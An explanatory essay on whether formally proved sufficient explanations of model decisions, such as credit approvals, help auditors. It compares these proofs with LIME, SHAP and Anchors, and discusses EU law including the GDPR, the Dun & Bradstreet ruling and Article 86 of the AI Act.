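# Do Provably Sufficient Explanations Make Automated Decisions More Auditable?

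## What a provably sufficient explanation is and what auditors need from one

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. A model takes in features of a person, such as income, debts and age, and returns a decision. Many of these models are neural networks, which consist of thousands or millions of numbers fitted to past data, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why the model rejected a particular applicant. Researchers in explainable AI build methods that give a reason for the decision.

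A provably sufficient explanation names a few features of a case and comes with a proof that, as long as those features keep their values, the model's output stays the same whatever values the other features take. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that returns "flu" for a patient who sneezes, has a headache, weighs 70 kg and is 40 years old. One possible explanation is the sneezing and the headache, because the network returns "flu" for every patient with both, at any weight and any age. The proof covers only the network's output, so it is not evidence that the patient has flu.

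Researchers disagree about how much such a proof helps an auditor, meaning someone who checks a model or its decisions on behalf of others. Some hold that auditors need guarantees of this kind. Others hold that no explanation produced after the fact can support an audit between parties who distrust each other. A middle position is that the guarantee helps only if outsiders can check the proof and the provider, who runs the model and supplies the explanations, cannot swap in a different model.

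### Sufficient sets, domains and verifiers

Write f for the model, x for the input that needs explaining and S for some of its features. S is a *sufficient set* for the decision f(x) if the following holds:

> for every x′ in the domain that agrees with x on S, f(x′) = f(x)

The full list of features always passes this test, because only x itself agrees with x on every feature, but a full list explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for a *minimal* set, which stops being sufficient if any single feature is removed. A minimal set is not always the smallest sufficient set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with three features in which the second and third together form a minimal set, because neither is sufficient alone, even though the first is sufficient by itself.

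Many authors call a provably sufficient explanation an "abductive explanation". In *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, Darwiche (2020) calls a minimal one a "sufficient reason". Joining all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or" gives what he calls its "complete reason".

A guarantee holds only over its *domain*, the set of inputs it covers. Gomes and colleagues let every feature range over a whole interval (a person's height, say, from 0.5 to 2.1 metres), so their proofs cover every possible input. Boumazouza and colleagues consider only inputs within a stated distance of x, which for an image can mean changes too faint for a person to notice. Such a guarantee is *distance-restricted*. The smaller domain contains fewer inputs that could break the guarantee, so smaller sets of features can pass the test, but the guarantee is weaker.

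A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove S sufficient by searching for a counterexample, meaning an input in the domain that agrees with x on S but gets a different decision. If none exists, S is sufficient. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) turn this search into a problem for standard solvers. They encode the network as linear constraints, with yes/no variables that record which units are switched on, then add constraints that fix the features in S to their values in x and require a different decision. If the solver shows that these constraints cannot all hold at once, it has proved that S is sufficient.

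A *complete* verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample, but it can take a long time. Faster methods sometimes fail to settle the question. Gomes and colleagues push the permitted range of each input through the network layer by layer. This gives every unit a range that is guaranteed to contain its true values but may be wider than necessary. If the decision holds across these ranges, the proof is valid. If not, the result is inconclusive, and they use the exact solver. Darwiche instead translates the classifier once into a logical circuit with identical behaviour. With a suitable type of circuit, a program can quickly extract the complete reason for any decision without going through the minimal sets one at a time.

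### A lender with three features

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features: high income (I), low debt (D) and membership of a favoured group (P). It approves an applicant when I AND (D OR P) is true. P is a *protected feature*, like sex or ethnicity, so the decision should not depend on it. The model approves three of the eight possible combinations of (I, D, P): (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1).

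The applicant (1,1,1) has all three features and gets the loan. To find a minimal sufficient set, Ignatiev and colleagues start with all the features and try dropping them one at a time. After each attempt, the verifier checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the decision. If it finds a counterexample, they put the feature back. Otherwise, they leave it out permanently.

| Order | Feature tried | Values still held | Counterexample | Result |
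|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, D, I | P | I = 1, D = 1 | none | drop P |
| | D | I = 1 | (1,0,0) | keep D |
| | I | D = 1 | (0,1,0) | keep I |
| D, P, I | D | I = 1, P = 1 | none | drop D |
| | P | I = 1 | (1,0,0) | keep P |
| | I | P = 1 | (0,0,1) | keep I |

Trying to drop P first gives {I, D}, while trying to drop D first gives {I, P}. Both sets are correct and minimal, and in this case no smaller set is sufficient over all eight applicants. The complete reason, (I AND D) OR (I AND P), contains both. Which set the procedure returns depends only on the order of the attempts. Whoever runs the procedure chooses that order, so they can keep P out of the explanation if they would prefer not to mention it.

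One pass through the features is enough, because dropping a feature only adds inputs for the verifier to consider. A feature that had to stay while many others were in place will still have to stay when fewer are. A model with n features therefore needs n calls to the verifier. Finding the *smallest* sufficient set is much harder, and Ignatiev and colleagues note that it can take exponentially many calls.

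Each attempt to drop a feature must start from the set left by the previous attempts. Either D or P can be dropped if the other stays, but someone who checked them separately and then dropped both would be left with {I}, which fails on the applicant (1,0,0). Boumazouza and colleagues note that two features may each be irrelevant alone yet matter jointly. Their method drops features in batches, so it needs a bound on the combined effect of the whole batch.

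A set can be minimal even if changing one of its features would not reverse the decision. D belongs to the minimal set {I, D}, yet if this applicant had high debt and was otherwise the same, she would be (1,0,1) and the lender would still approve her. D stays in the set because of the counterexample (1,0,0), which changes both D and P. An applicant could easily read {I, D} and wrongly conclude that she would have lost the loan with more debt.

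The other is how much the explanation depends on the domain. If the domain includes only applicants who differ from (1,1,1) in at most one feature, {I} is sufficient by itself, because (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) are both approved and (1,0,0), which differs in two features, is excluded. The proof is still valid, but the explanation no longer includes low debt or group membership.

### LIME, SHAP and Anchors

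Gomes and colleagues point out that most methods for explaining models are heuristic. These methods estimate an explanation from samples or from the model's gradients, without proving anything about it. Three of them come up often in arguments about audits.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula (usually a weighted sum of features) that approximates the model's outputs, with the copies closest to the input counting most. The features with the largest weights are the explanation. LIME does not prove that the formula matches the model on other altered copies, or that the features with large weights determine the decision.

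SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, filling in those not yet added with values from typical cases, and credits each feature with its average effect on the output over every possible order. Software often estimates these averages from samples. Even when exact, a feature's average effect does not guarantee that the decision would stay the same if other features changed.

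In the lender example, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 3/8 and the output for (1,1,1) is 1. SHAP divides the gap of 15/24 into 11/24 for income and 2/24 each for low debt and group membership. The equal split is informative because it shows the protected feature's contribution, which {I, D} leaves out. But nobody could work out from these three numbers that I and D together guarantee approval while D and P together do not.

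Anchors comes closest to a sufficient set. It searches for an if-then rule under which the model keeps giving the same decision in at least a chosen share of sampled cases, often 95%. The decision may differ in the remaining cases and for people unlike those in the sample. Darwiche describes these rules as approximations of sufficient reasons, "optimistic" when a rule leaves out features that a sufficient reason needs and "pessimistic" when it includes extra ones. Suppose 4% of the lender's high earners have heavy debts and are outside the favoured group. The rule "high income, therefore approved" then holds for 96% of high earners and passes a 95% threshold, but it leaves out the 4% whom the lender rejects, and a good auditor would want to know about them first.

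### What auditors ask, and what they can see

One question an auditor of this lender may face is whether a particular decision was lawful, for example after a customer complains. To answer it, the auditor has to know which grounds determined the decision and whether the law allows them. A sufficient set helps only with identifying the grounds.

A regulator may want to know instead whether the model discriminates. Darwiche counts a decision as biased if changing only protected features would change it, and a classifier as biased if it makes at least one biased decision. The approval of (1,1,1) is unbiased by this definition, because she would get the loan without P. The lender's model is still biased, because it approves (1,0,1) and refuses (1,0,0). An auditor who examined only the first applicant's file could correctly find that decision unbiased and miss the bias in the model.

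An auditor also needs to know whether the reason the lender gave is true. For {I, D}, this means checking whether income and debt settle the decision in the model the auditor examined, and whether that model produced the decision. An Austrian case shows that a stated reason can differ from what happened. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records the Vienna court's view that there were clear signs that this information was contrary to the facts.

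How fully an auditor can answer these questions depends on their access to the model. Auditors who have the whole model, including its parameters, can run a verifier themselves. They can test the provider's explanation, look for other minimal sets, and choose the domain and the order in which to drop features. The method of Ignatiev and colleagues requires this access because it starts by encoding the whole model as constraints.

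Other auditors can only query the model by submitting made-up applicants. They can refute a claimed sufficient set with one counterexample, but confirming one can take many more queries. For the lender, confirming {I, D} takes two queries, one for each value of P. With thirty yes/no features left free, it takes 2³⁰, a little over a billion. If the free features can take any value in a range, no finite number of queries can prove sufficiency unless the auditor knows something more about the model. These auditors also have to assume that the system answering their queries is the one that handles real customers.

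The applicant usually has neither kind of access and sees only the explanation. But Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a data protection authority obtain from a company all the information it needs for its tasks. In principle, the authority could therefore become an auditor who holds the model.

### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR also lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 lets them express their point of view and contest the decision. The main question in CK's case was how much information counts as meaningful.

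The agency had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to have the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

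The Court of Justice set a different standard, holding that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

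A short sufficient set meets the demand for brevity, but it fits the Court's suggestion less well because it identifies the changes that would have made *no* difference. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), the only minimal sufficient set is {D, P}. This tells her that with high debt and no membership, no level of income would have got her the loan. It would be more useful to her to know that she would have got it with low debt. The guarantee is more relevant to the words "actually applied", which require the explanation to be true, although the ruling does not require a mathematical proof.

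The Court also ruled that a company that regards the information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the individual may see. A member state cannot decide this in advance by denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did. The individual therefore receives a readable explanation, and the authority or court can examine the information behind it.

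*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, adds a right to ask the deployer (the organisation using the system, here the lender) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used for credit scoring of individuals. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR provisions concern decisions based solely on automated processing, so the main use of Article 86 is probably for decisions that an employee makes using a model's output.

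Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. Shortly before that date, however, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which hold the core rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The postponed sections include the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. In a note on the proposed delay, the Council of the EU said that no AI system counts as high-risk until that part applies. If that reading holds for the final text, Article 86 has nothing to apply to before December 2027, and a refused borrower has to rely on the GDPR until then.

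## The case that auditors need guaranteed explanations

An explanation that misdescribes the lender's model does not help the refused applicant or the authority that handles her complaint. The researchers who build provably sufficient explanations argue that LIME, SHAP and Anchors often produce such explanations, and that users cannot tell which ones are wrong. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and Nina Narodytska came to the subject from work on logic solvers, and Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan came from verifying neural networks. Both groups think explanations of high-stakes decisions should come with a proof.

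### Checking heuristic explanations with a solver

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) begins with a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model scores each class using one yes/no question, such as whether the animal is venomous for reptiles or has a tail for amphibians, and picks the class with the highest score. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins, therefore reptile". But a toad in the same dataset also fits the rule, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. The rule therefore cannot explain why the model treats the two animals differently.

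The solver returns six features for the pit viper: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. The tail is included because an animal without one scores 0.008 for amphibian, which is higher than the −0.044 that a non-venomous animal scores for reptile. Once all six features are fixed, every other class scores below −0.05. Reptile then has the highest score even if the animal has no venom, so venom is not on the list.

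The same solver can also check explanations from other methods. Ignatiev and colleagues searched for counterexamples to LIME and Anchors explanations of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They used five public datasets about income, loans and crime. Ignatiev later added results for SHAP in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*. The table gives the share of explanations for which the solver found a counterexample.

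| Dataset | What the model predicts | Cases | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending | whether a loan turns out bad | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | reoffending after prison | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| COMPAS | reoffending by defendants | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German | credit risk | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

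Anchors did very well on the lending data, but that was an exception. On the German credit data it failed almost every time, partly because its rules used only about two features on average, while a minimal sufficient set had nine.

These percentages come from a harsh test, because none of the three methods guarantees a sufficient set. LIME and SHAP return weights, which the researchers had to turn into sets of features before checking them. They set the number of features for LIME to the size of a minimal set that their own program had found. Anchors is meant only to return a rule that holds in a large share of cases, so a single counterexample does not show that it failed.

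In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues tested whether the rules Anchors produces hold as often as it reports. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, because a logical formula can describe such a network exactly. They then used a counting program to estimate, among the inputs that fit a rule, the share that get the decision the rule predicts. For 300 cases from each of three datasets, Anchors reported that its rules held about 99% of the time. The estimated shares were lower by an average of 13 percentage points for lending, 25 for recidivism and 34 for income. On average, a rule for the income data therefore held for about 65% of the inputs that fit it.

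Some of that gap arises because the two programs measure different things. The count weights every combination of feature values equally, even unrealistic ones, while Anchors samples from the data. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differed from the original case in at most half of the free features, the gap fell to 20 points for income and 8 for lending, but was still 21 for recidivism. The counting program is also approximate and guarantees only loose accuracy, although earlier tests had found its actual errors to be small.

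All of these results are from 2019 and 2020 and concern small models of tabular data, but researchers still rely on them. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) write in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* that counterexamples can often prove heuristic explanations wrong, and the evidence they cite dates from those two years.

### Counterexamples that could never occur

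Ignatiev concedes that his negative results assume an explanation should hold over the entire feature space. That space includes people who cannot exist, such as an unmarried husband. A solver can use such a person to refute an explanation that would not mislead any real customer.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much this matters. Their program searches the training data for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if the person is a husband, then the person is married". The solver then ignores any input that breaks a rule. They repeated the check on 62 datasets, made from 24 public ones by dividing the numeric features into intervals in different ways. They tested boosted trees, binarized neural networks and decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules. The ranges below run from the best to the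 worst model type.

| Method | Explanations wrong, all inputs allowed | Explanations wrong, impossible inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 62–94% | 39–69% |
| Anchors | 76–93% | 26–30% |
| SHAP | 27–51% | 5–8% |

The exclusion makes a very large difference, especially for SHAP. But SHAP also benefits because Yu and colleagues turned its weights into sets by keeping every feature whose weight pointed towards the decision, and a long list is more likely to be sufficient than a short one. Most of the heuristic explanations that passed the check contained features they did not need. For the same reason, the figures for LIME and SHAP are not directly comparable with those from 2019 and 2020.

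An auditor should probably care more about the right-hand column, since it is closer to what happens to real people. Its results depend on the rules being accurate, though. On average, a rule held for more than 99% of the cases the researchers had kept out of the search. But the program found about 2,000 rules per dataset, so many real people could break at least one, and the guarantee does not cover anyone who does. Yu and colleagues partly address this with a procedure that lists the rules a particular proof depends on. An auditor who doubts one of those rules can remove it and run the proof again.

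Excluding impossible people weakens the argument against heuristic explanations but does not defeat it. More than a quarter of the rules from Anchors still failed, as did at least 39% of the explanations from LIME. SHAP was wrong in roughly 5% to 8% of cases. Someone who receives one of these explanations cannot tell from reading it whether it is wrong.

### The dispute over SHAP scores

Marques-Silva and his co-authors have a separate objection to SHAP, which would apply even if the software calculated every score exactly. They argue that SHAP can give a high score to a feature that does not matter and a score of zero to the only one that does. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model of two yes/no features that returns a number:

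| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

When both features are 1, the output is 1. Keeping feature 1 at 1 guarantees this output whatever value feature 2 takes, and {feature 1} is the only minimal sufficient set.

SHAP starts from the average output over all four inputs, which is 3/4, and adds the features in both possible orders. If feature 1 comes first, the average rises from 3/4 to 1, and adding feature 2 changes nothing. If feature 2 comes first, the average rises from 3/4 to 5/4, and adding feature 1 lowers it to 1. Feature 1 therefore gets credits of +1/4 and −1/4, which average to 0. Feature 2 gets credits of 0 and +1/2, which average to 1/4, so SHAP ranks the irrelevant feature above the only relevant one.

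Létoffé and colleagues report the same problem in a classifier with three features and in models whose output changes smoothly with the input, so the sudden jumps in this small table do not cause it. The examples are all constructed, so they do not show how often the problem affects models in use.

Zezhen Dawn He and Yaron Shaposhnik (2025) acknowledge that some studies have pointed out SHAP's limitations, but they defend its use by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP.

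A stronger defence is that the scores in the example correctly measure what SHAP is designed to measure. If someone knows nothing about the input and then learns that feature 2 is 1, the output they should expect rises from 3/4 to 5/4. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it is zero for a feature that belongs to some minimal sufficient set, or nonzero for a feature that belongs to none. This definition assumes that sufficiency is the right standard, which a defender of SHAP need not accept.

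But the defence will not reassure an auditor. Suppose feature 1, which has a score of zero, is the applicant's sex. Changing it alone moves the output from 1 to 3/2, while changing feature 2 alone does nothing. Many readers would take the zero to mean that sex played no part in the decision, and an auditor who did so would be wrong.

Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that keep the Shapley formula but change the value it divides among features. A group of features has value 1 if it is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise, and each feature gets credit for how often adding it makes the group sufficient. In the example, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

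For the approved applicant (1,1,1) in the lender example, the corrected scores are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for low debt and group membership. SHAP ranks the three features in the same order, so the two methods do not always disagree. Neither method's scores show which features are sufficient together.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé built a tool called nuSHAP to estimate these scores. It samples the orders in which features can be added and tests many groups of features for sufficiency. For complex models, proving sufficiency would take too long, so nuSHAP checks each group against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, and counts it as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample. The scores for these models, which are the hardest to check by other means, therefore lack the guarantee that motivated the correction.

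Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools on eleven datasets, giving both the same samples. They scored the agreement between the tools' feature rankings from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top places. Average agreement was 0 on images of handwritten digits, but it was 0.70 on one small dataset and 0.84 on another, so their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the results is too strong. Where agreement is low, the experiment shows that the two definitions of importance produce different rankings in practice, but it cannot show which definition is better.

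### A claim that one applicant can refute

If the lender tells an auditor that high income and low debt were enough to guarantee an applicant's approval, one refused applicant with both would prove the lender wrong. Checking the claim also takes less work than finding the set of features it names. The lender may have had to call the verifier once for every feature the model uses, but the auditor needs only one call to confirm that the set is sufficient and one more for each feature in the set to confirm that it is minimal.

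The auditor does not have to trust the verifier either. Ignatiev points out that many solvers can record their proofs, which a separate program can check. When a set fails, the auditor can ask for more counterexamples to see what kinds of people the lender's explanation is wrong about.

*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) proves that if changing one feature alone reverses a decision, every sufficient set for that decision contains that feature. In the lender example, the applicant (1,1,1) would lose her loan if her income were low and nothing else changed, so every sufficient set must contain income. An auditor who can only submit made-up applicants would therefore need only one query to reject an explanation that omits income. A similar rule covers pairs. The applicant would also lose her loan if she lacked both low debt and group membership, but not if she lacked only one of them,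 so every sufficient set contains at least one of the two.

Importance scores are harder to test. No single applicant could prove SHAP's numbers for the lender wrong, because they are averages over many applicants, and they change with the choice of applicants. If the lender compares the applicant (1,1,1) only with other people on high incomes, instead of with all eight kinds of applicant, the score for income falls from 11/24 to zero, and low debt and group membership get 1/8 each. Both sets of numbers are correct Shapley values. An auditor also can't decide between SHAP's scores and the corrected ones by testing the model, because no input would show which definition of importance is right.

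This contrast is easy to overstate. A sufficient set depends on its domain much as a SHAP score depends on its comparison group. For example, if the domain includes only people with high incomes, low debt is sufficient by itself. If the lender states the comparison group and the formula, an auditor who has the model can recalculate the SHAP scores and catch a mistake, at least for a small model. An Anchors explanation is also a definite claim, as the counting experiment showed.

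In practice, a false claim of sufficiency is still easier to expose than a false average, because there is always a particular input that contradicts it. An auditor can show that input to the lender or a court, and anyone with access to the model can run it and see the different decision. To expose a false average, the auditor has to persuade the same people to accept a whole calculation, including the choice of population. This difference could matter a great deal in a dispute between a regulator and a bank's lawyers.

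### What has been proved and what has been inferred

The theorem behind these explanations holds only for one model and one domain. Strictly, it applies to the model as Ignatiev and colleagues encode it in constraints. A solver usually computes with exact numbers, while the software that handles real applications rounds them, so the two could give different results in a borderline case even when the encoding is otherwise faithful.

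The proof usually covers only the model's decision, not its confidence. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, studied this in boosted trees, which give a confidence value with each decision. A sufficient set for someone whom the model approves with 95% confidence may also cover people whom it only just approves. Chagas and colleagues calculated the lowest confidence among the inputs an explanation covers, and found that it was often much lower than in the case being explained. Their method can also search for a set that guarantees both the decision and a chosen level of confidence, and these explanations are only slightly longer.

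Some claims about trust go beyond what the proofs establish. Ignatiev argues that rigorous explanations are correct over the entire feature space and that this "makes them trustable". This follows if "trustable" means that the explanation accurately describes the model. But correctness does not guarantee that people will trust the explanation, or that they should trust the model, and his experiments tested the explanations without measuring how readers responded to them. Rocha Filho and colleagues suggest that correct and concise explanations could lead to a more trustworthy financial system, but their experiments measured computing time and how many cases each explanation covered.

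Bassan and Katz write that heuristic methods are "possibly failing to meet the regulatory guidelines" of bodies such as the European Union and the OECD. This worry is reasonable, and the Court of Justice's later demand for an explanation of what was "actually applied" gives it some support. A heuristic explanation that misdescribes the model would have trouble meeting the Court's standard. But one that happens to be accurate could meet it without proof, and a provably sufficient set could still fail if the applicant couldn't understand it.

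A solver can do even less to establish accountability. If a bank proved that an applicant's postcode and low income guaranteed her refusal, it would still have to show that it was entitled to refuse her on those grounds.

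## The case that explanations after the fact cannot support an audit

A lender that has to explain a refusal knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations (those produced after the decision) unsuitable for holding the lender to account. They examined LIME, SHAP and DiCE, a program that looks for input changes that would have reversed the decision. They did not examine provably sufficient explanations, so each step of their argument needs to be rechecked for those.

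### Opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin cancer detection tool works closely with the doctors who will use it, and both want the explanations to be as helpful as possible. Developers who debug their own models are also in a cooperative setting. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial one, because it gains most from an explanation that the customer cannot contest.

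People who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to explain themselves honestly, because a false explanation makes others trust them less later. An applicant refused by a bank typically gets one explanation and cannot test it, so the bank risks little by misleading her.

A proof makes the lender's incentives matter less, though it does not change them. If the lender proves that {I, D} is sufficient, the proof is valid even if the lender would have preferred to mislead. This helps an authority that holds the model and can check the proof. The applicant still has only the lender's word, and even a truthful lender can choose which facts to disclose.

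### No single true reason

A refused applicant might ask whether her income or her postcode was responsible, but Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique internal reason for its decision. LIME and SHAP would produce different explanations, both plausible, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. An examiner can reject an explanation that has nothing to do with the model, but cannot say which of two reasonable ones is more correct.

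A fixed logical definition answers part of this objection. If a regulator asks for a minimal sufficient set over a stated domain, the lender's answer is either right or wrong, and a complete verifier can in principle check which. But there may be several right answers. The approved applicant (1,1,1) has two minimal sufficient sets in a model with only three features, so the ambiguity does not come from complexity. Her complete reason, which joins the two sets, is unique for that model and domain.

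Someone still has to choose sufficiency as the standard. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026) found that existing tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects a model can disagree about the same explanation. They argue that a concrete setting can narrow the choice of test. Sufficiency seems a good standard for an auditor who wants to know whether the stated grounds determined a decision, but a poorer one for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

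However an explanation is defined, it cannot supply facts that the model lacks. Bordt and colleagues describe a medical model whose inputs include a patient's age and blood pressure but not whether he smokes. An explanation might name his age when smoking caused the disease. A proof about the model would also leave out smoking.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can use a post-hoc explanation to contest a decision, because the explanation has no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the output. This claim is too strong for a proved sufficient set, which has an exact relationship to the model's behaviour, though not to its internal steps. The refused applicant (1,0,0), whose set is {D, P}, can use it to object that membership should not count.

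### How much the provider can choose

If several explanations are defensible, the provider can pick the one that suits it. To show how much choice the provider has, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on the Adult-Income data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from twelve features. They then explained its prediction for one person with LIME, DiCE and two versions of SHAP. The four sets of importance scores differed markedly. One version of SHAP gave the person's age a high score, while DiCE ranked capital gains first.

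One could object that the four methods have no reason to agree because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues reply that this supports their argument, since a provider may use any of the methods. Their figures show examples of disagreement, but the researchers did not measure how often the methods conflict. They also found people for whom two methods gave very similar scores.

A single method can also produce many explanations to choose from. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a smaller loan or a longer credit history. On the German Credit data, which describes each borrower by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could choose the one that raises the fewest questions.

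The provider also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could still explain the two models quite differently for a patient on whom they agreed. The provider may also pick the reference data that SHAP uses for comparison, which can change the scores greatly, as in the lender example.

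A regulator that requires minimal sufficient sets prevents the lender from choosing the method and reference data. The lender can still influence the result by choosing the domain and the order in which it tries to drop features. The regulator could specify the domain and ask for all the minimal sets, at least when there are few enough to list.

The lender's choice of model is harder to remove. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a simpler one, I AND D. The two models differ on only one of the eight kinds of applicant, (1,0,1). If few such people apply, the models will look about equally accurate. Yet the applicant (1,1,1) now has one minimal sufficient set, {I, D}, instead of two. The proof is still truthful in this case, because the new model does ignore group membership.

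Even if a provider fully discloses its procedure, an auditor may not learn how it chose its explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that an auditor who receives the provider's stated method for choosing counterfactuals can check that the explanations follow from it. But the provider may have chosen them by another criterion and then disclosed a respectable one that happens to fit the audited cases. With sufficient sets, an auditor who has the model can look for alternative sets independently, so the provider's motive matters less.

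*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that useful explanations of single decisions cannot exist for arbitrarily complex models, even if everyone is honest and the software computes the explanations perfectly. The argument therefore does not depend on a conflict of interest. A sufficient set that leaves some features free is informative because the model makes the same decision for everyone who shares the listed values. But a complex model may have no such set. For example, a lender might approve an applicant whenever an odd number of thirty yes/no features are "yes". Changing any one feature reverses the decision, so the only sufficient set contains all thirty. A proof that this set is sufficient would be correct, but the auditor would learn nothing from it beyond the decision itself.

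### Testing the decisions directly

To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must at least be able to submit made-up applicants to it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this no longer needs the explanation and should look for bad decisions directly. For example, she could run her own dataset through the model and compare approval rates between groups, either among all applicants or only among those who would repay.

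In the lender example, the two queries (1,0,1) and (1,0,0) are enough to expose the bias. The explanation {I, D} for another applicant would not have led the auditor to them.

Bordt and colleagues give the same advice for an examiner who has the source code and training data. She can retrain the system and run much more powerful tests, but she should still ignore the provider's explanations.

This is the strongest part of their case, and a proof of sufficiency does not answer most of it. An authority that holds the model can run a verifier itself, so it doesn't need the lender to compute sufficient sets. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. By that standard, a sufficient set that the examiner computes is a good test, and the objection applies only to relying on a set the lender chose.

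An examiner who queries the model could easily find a biased pair of applicants by luck or good judgement, but with many features she could not try every pair, so finding none would not clear the model. A verifier with access to the model can search for such a pair and, if it finishes without finding one, prove that none exists. Like querying, this tests the model directly, without explaining any individual decision.

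Direct testing helps less when the dispute is about the explanation itself. In the Austrian credit case, one question was whether the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK was true, and comparing approval rates between groups could not have answered it. A provider's explanation can also be worth examining as evidence. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), a study of language models that classify text, found that explanations can expose tampering that the labels alone do not, but calls them "useful traces, not certificates".

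Bordt and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish what an examiner can learn from testing a system with queries, and that fully examining a large system could take more staff and money than a regulator has. The lender might also answer the queries with a different model from the one it uses on customers, a problem that some researchers try to solve with cryptography.

### Using only models that people can read

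The other option is to stop using models that need a separate explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that always matched the model would itself be the model, so nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one decision in ten, and a reader cannot tell which.

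This argument works against explanations that approximate the whole model with a simpler one, but not against a sufficient set, which covers only people who have the listed values. Rudin also objects that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out too much. That objection does apply to {I, D}, which omits the role of group membership in other decisions.

Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough for people to follow, such as a short list of rules. One such list predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the defendant has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they use the defendant's sex. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk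 score that uses more than 130 factors.

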